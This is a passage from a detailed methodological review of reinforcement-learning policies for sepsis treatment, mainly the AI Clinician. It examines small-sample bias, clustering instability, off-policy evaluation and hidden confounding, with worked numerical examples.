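One of these patients had recently had a heart bypass operation. About 12 hours into her stay, a scan showed signs of fluid on her lungs. Within a day she was awake and breathing without a ventilator, and staff were using a diuretic to remove the extra fluid. She went home in good condition five days after the operation. Most of the measurements in her state were normal, and clinicians usually gave such patients no vasopressor and about 30 ml of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the drip open. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg per kg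 per minute. Ji and colleagues think this would probably have made fluid on the lungs more likely.

Patients were in this state 632 times in the training data, and clinicians chose the recommended treatment six times. All six patients survived. Of the 161 who got the usual treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. If the recommended treatment's survival rate were also 92%, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time (0.92^6), but a group of 161 would almost never survive without a death.

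An algorithm that picks the treatment with the best average outcome will tend to pick one that few patients received. For example, suppose clinicians had tried five treatments on six patients each, all with a true survival rate of 92%. The chance that all six patients survive on at least one of the treatments is 99%. The AI Clinician compares Q values rather than raw survival rates, but small samples distort Q values in much the same way.

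The six clinicians may also have had a reason that isn't in the record. If their patients were bleeding after surgery, for example, fluid and a vasopressor could have been right for those patients but wrong for the woman who was recovering.

Her case was not unusual. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which clinicians chose the recommended treatment least often, about six times per state. In 99 of them, the usual treatment included no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the states, with a large dose in 49. The 100 states account for 26% of the steps in the training data, so some of the policy's general preference for vasopressors may come from small samples.

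Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, had already answered a similar worry in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They wrote that the policy does not suggest decisions that clinicians almost never made. As evidence, they reported that more than 5% of recorded decisions matched the recommendation in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer did.

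### Minimal treatment for the sickest

Gottesman and colleagues found what looks like the opposite fault. When they applied a standard algorithm to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for those with the most severe organ failure.

Clinicians treat the sickest sepsis patients aggressively and many die anyway, so every common treatment for them has a poor survival record. Almost none of these patients go untreated, so the data contain little evidence that leaving them untreated would be worse. An algorithm trained on survival therefore rates options clinicians rarely or never tried above treatments that often ended in death.

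Clinicians rarely give vasopressors to stable patients or withhold them from patients in severe shock, yet the policy recommended both. When nearly all clinicians agree, often for good reason, the records contain the least evidence about the alternative, so an algorithm that chooses treatments only by their average outcome is most likely to be wrong.

Gottesman and colleagues also trained a policy that could decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more help and ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared when the policy could also select fluids and vasopressors.

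The AI Clinician is similarly limited because it can choose only fluids and vasopressors. The man with lung cancer whom Ji and colleagues described improved quickly after doctors drained more than a litre of fluid from around his lung. Drainage is not one of the 25 actions, so the algorithm can only link his improvement to whatever fluid and vasopressor he was getting at the time.

### Restarting the clustering

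Gottesman and colleagues also tested how much the recommendations depended on how patients were grouped. They used k-means, the clustering method behind the AI Clinician, but with 100 groups. K-means starts with randomly placed centres, assigns each patient summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps. Different starting centres can produce different groups.

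Researchers restarted the clustering four times and trained a new policy each time, using the same patients and the same algorithm. On average, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the original 26% of the time. With 200 clusters instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%. Two policies that chose at random among 25 treatments would agree 4% of the time.

A patient near the edge of one group can end up in another after a restart, and the treatment that looks best may differ between the two groups. If a recommendation depends on half a dozen patients, moving two or three of them can change it.

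This tests the AI Clinician only indirectly, because the AI Clinician had 750 groups, though dividing patients into more groups also leaves fewer in each. The 26% may also exaggerate the problem, since policies that differ by one dose level count as disagreeing even when both doses might be reasonable. But if several treatments are about equally good for a patient, the policy has not found the best one, even though Komorowski and colleagues had offered individualised decisions.

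### Leaving intensive care on a vasopressor

In the simulations by Ji and colleagues, patients also often left intensive care while still receiving a vasopressor, which clinicians would normally wean them off first. Among real patients who were discharged and survived, 4.9% had a vasopressor in their last recorded step. Among simulated patients treated by the policy, 52.8% did, and 31.2% were on a large dose.

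The four-hour step may be part of the explanation, because it stores the highest vasopressor dose in that period. A patient who came off the drug in the first half hour and was stable for the rest of the step looks like one who stayed on it.

Another part may be how the code ends a patient's data, which covers at most 80 hours, or 20 steps. If a patient is still in intensive care at that point, the code adds an immediate move to survival or death, depending on whether the patient was alive at 90 days. Someone who was critically ill at step 20 and spent two more weeks recovering therefore seems to go straight from critical illness to survival.

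These artificial endings happen only at step 20, but the model's input doesn't include how long a patient has been in intensive care. It can match the overall number of endings only by making them too likely at earlier steps. It can then predict that a patient in severe shock will leave intensive care after a single four-hour step and be alive 90 days later. Two of the five simulations of the man with lung cancer ended after one step, though an average stay lasts about 3.3 days.

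In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that simulated stays averaged 14.51 steps and real ones 14.42, and took this as evidence that the model fitted well. Ji and colleagues found that, despite the similar averages, real stays clustered around a typical length while the simulated ones included far more short stays.

The simulated drug response was also wrong. A vasopressor raises blood pressure within about half an hour, and the bypass patient's pressure rose after a real dose. In the simulations of her, her pressure hardly changed in the step after the drug was started.

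### Excluding likely comfort-care patients

The AI Clinician's developers tried to leave out patients whose clinicians had withdrawn treatment. They excluded a patient if all three of these conditions held:

- the patient died within 24 hours of the end of the data window;
- the patient had received a vasopressor at some point;
- the vasopressor had stopped by the end of the window.

The rule misses patients in comfort care who never had a vasopressor, and patients whose ventilator was withdrawn while the drug was still running. It also missed the man with lung cancer, who chose comfort care later. And it would wrongly exclude a patient who recovered from shock, came off the vasopressor and then died of a sudden bleed.

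Because the rule depends on who died, it can also bias the remaining data. If two patients come off a vasopressor at the end of the window and one dies that night, only the survivor stays in the data. Some of the excluded deaths may have happened because clinicians stopped the drug too early, and the algorithm cannot learn from those. A recorded goal of care would separate these deaths from comfort-care deaths much better than the rule does.

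### Four-hour steps and 90-day rewards

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that the policy could harm patients. They had asked for the original code but had not received it in time, so they built their own version from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They also used one-hour steps. (Sun and Tang list the study among those with four-hour steps, which is a mistake.)

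One of their objections was that four-hour steps are too long for a drug that works almost at once. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a clinician starts a vasopressor. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the algorithm could learn to give the drug to patients whose pressure is normal. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is "quite coarse" and described it as an initial compromise between having enough data and capturing sudden changes.

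Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician's reward, which depended only on survival. They pointed out that clinicians balance short-term aims, such as adequate blood pressure and urine output, against long-term ones such as survival. They argued that rewarding only survival prevented the AI Clinician from learning how treatment relates to blood pressure.

The counts show how blood pressure changes after a vasopressor, whatever the reward, and a policy trained on survival should restore pressure if doing so keeps patients alive. This is hard to learn in practice because the reward arrives once per patient, up to 20 steps after a decision, so it is difficult to tell which dose contributed to the outcome.

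Komorowski and colleagues defended 90-day survival as the outcome that matters to patients. They cited trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels did not help patients live longer, and sometimes did harm. They added that clinicians often balance short-term and long-term goals badly, for example by giving too much fluid in order to improve blood pressure and urine output.

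This last point, about clinicians' objectives, may be true, but the AI Clinician is poor evidence for it. Its doses would differ from clinicians' doses if clinicians were aiming for good numbers, but also if they wanted patients to survive and knew things the algorithm did not.

### The patient left at low pressure

Jeter and colleagues illustrated their concern with one patient. The patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mm Hg for much of hours 20 to 35, and their version of the policy recommended no treatment.

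Komorowski and colleagues objected, fairly, that this was a different model and that a single hand-picked patient proves nothing. They then noted that the real clinicians had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They called this a very unusual decision at face value and wrote that "External factors most probably explain this peculiar profile". They suggested that Jeter and colleagues should perhaps have excluded the patient.

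The reply does not identify those factors. The patient might have been in comfort care, had a low baseline blood pressure, or had a faulty pressure sensor. These possibilities would mislead an algorithm in different ways. If the patient was in comfort care and died, the algorithm would treat the death as evidence against leaving low pressure untreated. If the sensor was faulty and the patient lived, it would treat the survival as evidence that a pressure of 50 is harmless.

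The developers concede, by appealing to external factors, that the records can omit the reason for a treatment decision. They also say that they do not claim to have excluded such patients from their own data, and they regard outliers as inevitable in a dataset with tens of thousands of patients. A large dataset reduces the effect of random outliers but not the bias from a hidden confounder, as in the fluid example.

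This patient stood out because any intensivist knows that a pressure of 50 normally calls for action. If the missing reason had led to an ordinary-looking dose, nobody would have noticed it. The algorithm can't distinguish even this obvious case from ordinary care, and treats those ten hours as normal evidence about low blood pressure.

The concession also weakens the criticism. Jeter and colleagues treated the lack of a recommendation as an error because the guideline target is 65. If the clinicians had a good reason to accept 50, more treatment might have been wrong for this patient. The blood pressure and doses alone don't show whether they had such a reason. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing.

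### Sepsis policies in 2025 and 2026

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) keeps much of the AI Clinician's design, including the MIMIC-III data, four-hour steps and 25 treatments. It adds a language model that imitates clinicians and proposes several treatments. A second model, trained on patients' outcomes, then chooses one of them. Because the proposals imitate clinicians' decisions, very unusual treatments are less likely, but Pei and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee enough data for every treatment chosen.

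Another language model then writes a rationale for the chosen treatment. Pei and colleagues separated the two steps so that a persuasive explanation could not influence the choice. The separation also means that a clinician can't learn from the rationale why the second model selected that dose, but can still use it to check the patient's measurements.

Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give later rewards. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models (2026) sets the discount factor γ at 0.7 to emphasise short-term effects, so a reward 13 steps away counts for 1% of its value, compared with 88% at the AI Clinician's 0.99. *medR* (2026) focuses on designing better rewards, using 7,501 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and the usual 25 treatments.

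Newer policies also disagree about treatment. *Smart Imitator* recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave, as the AI Clinician did. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), which allows for actions hidden from the analyst, compares simple rules for giving fluid and favours always giving it. Its estimated organ failure score was 62.1 with fluid at every step and 68.6 with none. The disagreement shows how much the advice can depend on how researchers set up the problem. It is not a direct contradiction, because *Learning from the Unseen* measured organ failure instead of survival and did not consider dose.

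Many of Sun and Tang's policies scored slightly above clinicians on stored data, but their doses were very different from the clinicians', which Sun and Tang say may limit the policies' clinical use. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) goes further, treating a clinician's choice as highly suboptimal by its policy's standards if the policy gives that choice a low probability. The patient with a pressure of 50 shows why this interpretation is risky, since the clinician may have had a reason that was missing from the policy's inputs.

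Other groups have studied narrower decisions. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied steroid doses in 24-hour steps. In the most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined only when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. They addressed two of Jeter and colleagues' complaints by using one-hour steps and a reward that combined hospital death with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

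Kalimouttou and colleagues developed their rule on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, but clinicians gave it to 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions agreed with the rule.

The result was sensitive to the set-up. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when all parts of the reward had equal weight. Missing information is also a concern, because the data did not include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to explain the whole association. If it made both departure from the rule and death about 1.46 times as likely, that would be enough. (They describe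 a factor that makes adherence and death more likely, but that would hide a benefit, not create one.)

Comfort care could be such a factor. Clinicians are unlikely to add a second vasopressor for a patient whose family is considering withdrawing treatment, and that patient is likely to die. The rule would usually have recommended the drug, so the death would count as evidence against departing from the rule. It is unknown whether this happened often enough to explain the result.

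In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care director Natalie Achamallah said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

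## Can past records show that a learned policy beats clinicians?

The AI Clinician's developers scored their policy well above the clinicians without using it to treat any patients. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how patients would fare under one policy from data produced under another. Claims that a learned policy beats clinicians usually rest on off-policy evaluation or a cruder method.

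### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's score, relies on patients who happened to receive the treatments that the new policy would have recommended. Gottesman and colleagues write the basic estimate as:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ_n w_n R_n, where w_n = Π_t π_e(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

N is the number of patients, and R_n is the total reward for patient n. π_e is the policy being evaluated, and π_b is the clinicians' policy. The ratio at each step is the probability of the treatment the patient received under π_e, divided by its probability under π_b. The patient's weight, w_n, is the product of these ratios over the whole stay.

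Here are three invented patients with three steps each. Survival earns +100 and death −100.

| Patient | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 12 | survived |
| B | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.2 | died |
| C | 0.9 / 0.45 = 2 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 0 / 0.3 = 0 | 0 | died |

Patient A twice received a treatment that the new policy favours and clinicians seldom choose, so A counts as 12 patients. Patient C received one treatment that the new policy would never give, so C has a weight of zero, although the other two steps fitted the policy well. The estimate is (12 × 100 − 0.2 × 100) / 3, or about 393, which is impossible because no patient can score more than 100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, 12.2, instead of the number of patients. That gives 97,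 which is possible, but nearly all of it comes from patient A, the only one of the three who survived.

The effective sample size is the number of patients who in practice influence such an estimate. A common formula for it is (Σw)² / Σw². It would give 3 if the three patients had equal weights, but here it gives 1.03.

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend exactly one treatment in each state. A patient then has nonzero weight only if clinicians gave the recommended treatment at every step. If they do so half the time, about one patient in eight still has nonzero weight after three steps, and one in 8,192 after 13.

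### Fitted Q-evaluation

Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, avoids multiplying ratios. The researcher trains a model to predict Q, the value of giving each treatment in each state if the new policy chooses all later treatments. For the last step of a stay, the model learns to predict the final reward from the patient's state and the treatment given. For the step before, it learns to predict any immediate reward plus the value of the next state if the new policy chooses the next treatment. The researcher works back to the start of the stay, then averages the predicted values over all patients' first states.

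Every patient contributes to this estimate, including those whose clinicians disagreed with the policy. But the model still produces a number for treatments that hardly anyone received, and the output may contain little to warn the researcher that the number is a guess.

Skipping this second model and using the Q values from the policy's own training tends to overestimate the policy's value because, as with the AI Clinician, training favours treatments whose results look good by chance. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two approaches on stroke records in about 450 training runs. The estimates from the training Q values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

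Simulating patients from an estimated model has a similar problem. Gottesman and colleagues used this method to estimate a value of about 70 for a sepsis policy. With their discount factor and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50. A score of 70 would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care after about seven steps.

### The assumption behind every method

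All these methods assume that the data include every confounder. More precisely, among patients with the same recorded history, the clinician's choice must not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Statisticians call this sequential ignorability. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) note that researchers often leave the assumption unstated, and they consider it almost always false when the rule behind the recorded decisions is unknown, partly because clinicians act on observations and conversations that nobody codes into the record.

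Importance sampling needs the assumption because the analyst estimates π_b from the recorded state alone. Fitted Q-evaluation needs it because the model treats patients with the same recorded state as comparable. In the fluid example, both methods would estimate the survival rate with fluid for everyone as 0.9, but the true rate is 0.74.

The error can grow quickly over a long stay. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a toy case in which half the patients will do well and half badly, whether or not they are treated. Clinicians have a slight sense of which are which, and at each step they give a drug to 59% of those who will do well and 41% of the others. After one step, 59% of treated patients do well, so the drug looks mildly useful. Among patients who got the drug at all 13 steps, 99% do well. Importance sampling would therefore estimate a success rate of 99% for always treating and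 1% for never treating, when the true rate for both is 50%.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Even without hidden confounders, there may be too few patients whose recorded treatment matches the learned policy for a useful estimate. Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly split their MIMIC-III sepsis patients at random, trained a policy on 80% and evaluated it on the rest. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight under the learned policy.

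Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps, or more than two days, for patients in general. A short stay has fewer decisions on which the clinician and the policy can disagree, so patients with short stays are more likely to keep their weight. Even 25 is a generous count, because it ignores differences in weight among the patients who remain.

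The learned policy's odd recommendations only partly explain why so few patients keep any weight in the evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that always gives the treatment clinicians most often chose in that state, which is as close to clinicians as a deterministic policy can get. Only 167 patients kept any weight, and their stays averaged six steps. The researchers suggest spreading the policy's recommendations over several treatments, which would let more patients count but would change the policy being evaluated. Namkoong and colleagues had trouble with overlap beyond about ten steps even in a simulator, where they could control how the doctor behaved.

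With so few patients, the answer depended on the choice of estimator. Unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. A weighted estimator that also used a model of the rewards ranked the learned policy above the clinicians. But the model's values were already too high, and treating at random and never treating had similar median scores with wide ranges. With a weighted estimator that didn't use the model, the learned policy's lead disappeared, and the policy that scored best was never to give anyone fluids or vasopressors.

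This happened because the estimate counted only patients who had received neither treatment at any step, and most of them were not very ill. In principle, the weights should correct for that. Clinicians rarely leave a patient in severe shock untreated, so any such patient would get an enormous weight to represent all the patients in severe shock who were treated. But there were hardly any such untreated patients, so the estimate described healthier patients instead. Recording everything clinicians knew would not have solved this problem.

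### The zero-drug dispute

Jeter and colleagues had noticed the same oddity in the AI Clinician's published results. In one figure comparing policies across 500 versions of the model, a "zero-drug" policy scored higher than the clinicians in most versions. They argued that the clinicians' score includes very sick patients who died despite good care, while another policy's score leaves out those it would have treated differently. They added that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, so the data included a large group of healthier people for whom doing nothing looked like a good decision.

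In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug policy's score cannot be compared with the others, because weighted importance sampling "only evaluates the healthiest patients" in that case. But they denied that the AI Clinician's score had the same problem. They argued that if the method strongly favoured untreated patients, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. They also noted that the clinicians' policy is closer to zero-drug than the AI Clinician's is, yet scored lowest of the three.

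The reply accounts for the zero-drug score, but neither argument shows that the AI Clinician's score is reliable. Importance sampling only scored the finished versions of the policy, so a bias in the scoring would not necessarily affect the doses. The clinicians' low score is also uninformative, because evaluating their policy on their own data gives every patient a weight of 1 and counts every death, however closely the policy resembles zero-drug. The AI Clinician's score comes mainly from patients whose treatment resembled its recommendations. These patients are selected differently from the zero-drug patients, but they are still a selected group being compared with all patients.

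Jeter and colleagues also confuse training with scoring when they suggest that importance sampling taught the AI Clinician to avoid treating very sick patients. The results from their own version of the policy weaken part of their explanation. All of their patients had received both treatments, and 40% died. Their best policy scored 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the clinicians, and a score of 40 would mean that deaths fell to about 30%. A large apparent gain can therefore arise without a pool of patients who never needed treatment.

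The developers could settle the matter by listing the patients who carry weight in the AI Clinician's evaluation and comparing their severity and length of stay with everyone else's. Three of the developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had already helped Gottesman and colleagues do much of this for a similar policy, and they found that the weight fell on 25 patients with short stays. In their reply, the developers give no such figures for the AI Clinician, though they acknowledge that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that the confidence interval may be biased.

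### Plotting deaths against disagreement

Some researchers use a simpler check, plotting mortality against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If mortality is lowest where the gap is zero, the curve is U-shaped and the policy seems to recommend the right dose.

Gottesman and colleagues got this U-shape for their learned policy. They got it again when they drew the same plot for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

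For the policy that never treats, the gap is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap. The other policies produce similar curves because of how the researchers divided the doses into levels. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so recommendations from all but the top level are close to zero compared with the largest doses. The curve therefore mostly shows how mortality varies with the dose clinicians gave, almost regardless of the policy.

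Averaging over a stay also lets opposite dosing differences cancel out. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their original plot counts a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little as a perfect match. They redrew the plot with the total absolute difference, which fixes that error but does not remove the link between severity and dose.

The AI Clinician's plots also differed between databases. Jeter and colleagues observed that mortality nearly doubled in MIMIC-III when patients received much less fluid than recommended, while in the Philips data a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres made no apparent difference. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the MIMIC-III test set was much smaller, and that it is unclear whether restricting fluid makes outcomes worse in sepsis. Both points are reasonable, but if nobody knows whether giving less is harmful, the plot is poor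 evidence that the recommended amount is best.

### Agreement and mortality in a sedation study

Researchers still present this kind of association as evidence. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used 47,144 stays from MIMIC-IV to train two policies for hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. They trained one only to reduce reported pain, and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, weighting deaths ten times as heavily.

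For each test stay, they scored agreement as 1 minus the average gap between the recommended and recorded doses, with each gap divided by the largest recorded dose of that drug. Mortality tended to be higher in stays that agreed more closely with the pain-only policy (a correlation of +0.119) and lower in stays that agreed more closely with the joint policy (−0.316). They conclude that valuing survival could be critical for learning safer policies.

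Their own analysis suggests another explanation. As patients' burden of other illnesses rose, clinicians' doses moved closer to the pain-only policy and further from the joint one. The models were not given diagnoses, so they must have detected signs of these illnesses in measurements and earlier doses. People with many illnesses are more likely to die anyway, which alone could produce both correlations.

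Suppose half the patients are less ill and half are more ill, with death rates of 5% and 30% whatever sedatives they get. Clinicians agree closely with the joint policy for 90% of the less ill patients and 50% of the more ill. Among patients with close agreement, 14% die, compared with 26% of the rest. If clinicians instead agree closely with the pain-only policy for 50% of the less ill patients and 90% of the more ill, 21% die with close agreement and 9% without it. Following the joint policy appears to reduce deaths and following the pain-only policy appears to increase them, although the doses don't affect anyone's survival.

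The joint policy also had an advantage from its training, which rewarded doses associated with survival. Such a policy is likely to agree more with the treatment of survivors among new patients from the same hospital, whether or not the doses kept them alive. Comfort care could contribute to this, because clinicians give opioids to dying patients for pain and breathlessness. A model trained to avoid deaths could therefore learn to avoid opioids, and would then disagree with clinicians most about patients who were already dying. The joint policy did recommend less opioid and more propofol for patients with more illnesses.

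Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary, name confounding by indication as a limitation, and leave off-policy evaluation to future work. The correlations are good evidence that changing the reward changed how the policy treats frail patients, but not that following the joint policy would save lives. The change in treatment is still useful to know about, because a clinician should look carefully at a policy that responds to frailty with more opioids. Comparing patients with a similar burden of illness would be a more informative next step.

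### A gain that disappeared in stroke records

Rhee's stroke study used fitted Q-evaluation and still produced an apparent gain that did not last. It covered 44,894 patients treated at 20 South Korean hospitals from 2018 onwards. In the acute phase and again at discharge, the policy chose one of six options for preventing clots, some of which included a statin. Importance sampling was not feasible because the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.2% of the total.

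The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, measured from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), with a penalty if the patient got worse in the first three days. The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which is about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale. The smallest difference that matters clinically is about one point.

Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from their condition at the start, and subtracted the prediction from the reward. When Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). According to Rhee, the original reward largely reflected how ill patients were to begin with, and in the evaluation this wrongly appeared as a benefit of treatment. Rhee calls this problem "reward-embedded confounding".

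This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the prediction depends only on the patient's state at the start, before the policy has done anything. Subtracting it changes the value of any policy π to:

V′(π) = V(π) − c

Here c is the average prediction, discounted in the same way as the reward. The learned policy and the doctors start with the same patients, so c is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one value from the other. An exact evaluation would therefore give the same gain whether or not we subtract the prediction from the reward. As with Ng's shaping terms, subtracting the prediction wouldn't change which policy is best either. The reward can reflect initial severity to any degree without biasing the comparison, provided that the state includes severity and the model adjusts for it properly.

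The gain may have fallen partly because Rhee changed more than the prediction. The original reward had an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and the adjusted reward had neither. But Rhee also ran a comparison with fewer differences between the rewards, using disability after one year in 35,744 patients. The original reward subtracted the group's average disability, and the adjusted one subtracted each patient's predicted disability. The gain still fell, from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

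Rhee also seems to have trained a new policy for each reward. If so, the two figures describe different policies, and the change of reward affected the training as well as the evaluation, even though the best policy should be the same under both rewards.

Alternatively, the prediction may have used information missing from the policy's state, since the prediction model had 743 features and the state had only 421. If doctors acted on some of the extra features, leaving them out of the state would create ordinary confounding, which the subtraction could partly remove. However, the variables Rhee removed to form the state include disability at discharge and length of stay, which are known only after treatment begins. Rhee describes all 743 features as baseline information, but if these later measurements were among them, the subtraction may also have removed some of the treatment's real effect.

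The remaining explanation is estimation error. The prediction model accounted for 70% of the variation in disability, while any differences between treatments were tiny. A model that has to learn the effects of both severity and treatment can easily get severity slightly wrong, and the error then looks like a benefit of whichever treatment the healthier patients received. Another of Rhee's results supports this. Adjusting the disability part of the reward but not the penalty for early worsening gave −0.0065, which would make the policy significantly worse than the doctors. Adjusting the penalty as well raised the figure to 0.0025. Apart from the missing death penalty and recovery bonus, none of these adjustments should have changed the comparison, yet the results differ by more than the original gain.

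Rhee's study is therefore strong evidence that the gain of 0.0101 was unreliable, but weaker evidence about the cause, and it doesn't establish that 0.0025 is correct. The p-value of 0.0002 doesn't show that the gain was reliable, because Rhee calculated it from 15 evaluations with overlapping training patients. It shows that the procedure gave similar results each time, which a biased procedure can also do.

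Rhee also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to explain a result away. The gain that later disappeared had an E-value of 18.37, so it seemed very robust. Rhee argues that E-values cannot detect confounding inside the reward. A simpler explanation is that Rhee's formula uses the gain divided by its standard error, so it measures precision more than the size of the effect. Treating all 15 evaluations as independent raised the E-value to 302 without changing the gain.

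### How much hidden confounding can a result survive?

Sepsis researchers have done this kind of sensitivity analysis more carefully. Namkoong and colleagues set a limit, Γ, on how much hidden information could multiply the odds of a treatment for patients with the same record, so Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Using Oberst and Sontag's simulator, they compared giving antibiotics at the first step with withholding them, and let hidden information affect only that decision. The conclusion that antibiotics were better held up to Γ = 5.6, or 1.75 with a cruder calculation. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, applied a similar limit, Λ, to real MIMIC-III patients. To find plausible values, they left out recorded variables one at a time and measured how much the odds of treatment changed. The 90th percentile was 1.42 and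 the 99th was 2.48. As they raised Λ, the recommendations shifted from fluids alone towards vasopressors. They offer this as an illustration, not a medical analysis, and their method doesn't cover hidden factors that persist throughout a stay independently of the recorded state. A decision for comfort care usually persists, and its influence can be far larger than these limits. If clinicians give a vasopressor to 90% of patients in some state but only 5% of those in comfort care, the odds differ by a factor of 171.

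## Can missing information be detected or recovered?

A sensitivity analysis shows how much hidden information it would take to overturn a result, but not whether clinicians had any. A statistical test can sometimes prove that a record is incomplete, but never that it is complete. If clinicians know something unrecorded about patients' prospects and act on it, their decisions will be related to what happens next, even among patients with the same records.

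### Swapping decisions between matched patients

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a test. It treats a doctor's decision, Ŷ, as a prediction of the patient's outcome, Y, and tests the hypothesis that Ŷ and Y are independent given the recorded information, X. Under this hypothesis, the doctor's decision adds no information about the outcome beyond what is in the record.

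1. Pair up patients whose recorded information is identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count how many of the doctors' decisions turned out to be wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the two patients' decisions if it lands heads.
4. Count the wrong decisions again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, reject the hypothesis.

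The test needs no model of how doctors decide, and doctors can pass it even if an algorithm is more accurate than they are. That happened in a study of 3,617 emergency department patients with bleeding in the gut, whom doctors had to either admit or send home. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine items such as haemoglobin, pulse and blood pressure, and suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was back in hospital within 30 days.

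The doctors looked worse than the score when judged on accuracy alone. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% of all patients had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with 99% for the doctors.

Alur and colleagues then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine items. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. There were 44 such pairs, and in 42 of them the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. If doctors had known nothing relevant beyond the nine items, they would have had an even chance of being right in each pair, and a result this lopsided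 would occur less than once in a billion tries.

The doctors had information that the score lacks, but it was not necessarily missing from the hospital's records. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves them out, and the record may or may not list them. Admission itself could also explain part of the result, because a hospitalized patient is more likely to get a procedure than a similar patient at home. Alur and colleagues think this problem is small, because a specialist decides on the procedure and the study counted readmissions, but they acknowledge that the test doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome.

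In sepsis, that limitation is serious because clinicians give fluids and vasopressors to change the outcome. If doctors gave an effective drug at random, treated patients would do better than identical untreated ones, and the test would wrongly indicate that the doctors had private information. Researchers could avoid this by choosing an outcome that the treatment can't affect, such as the result of a blood culture taken before the decision but reported afterwards. If, among patients with the same record, those given more fluid were more likely to have bacteria in their blood, their doctors had probably noticed something that wasn't in the record.

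Matching patients would also be harder for sepsis, because the usual state has 48 measurements instead of nine items, so almost no two patients are alike. Alur and colleagues say their procedure does not extend naturally to so many variables.

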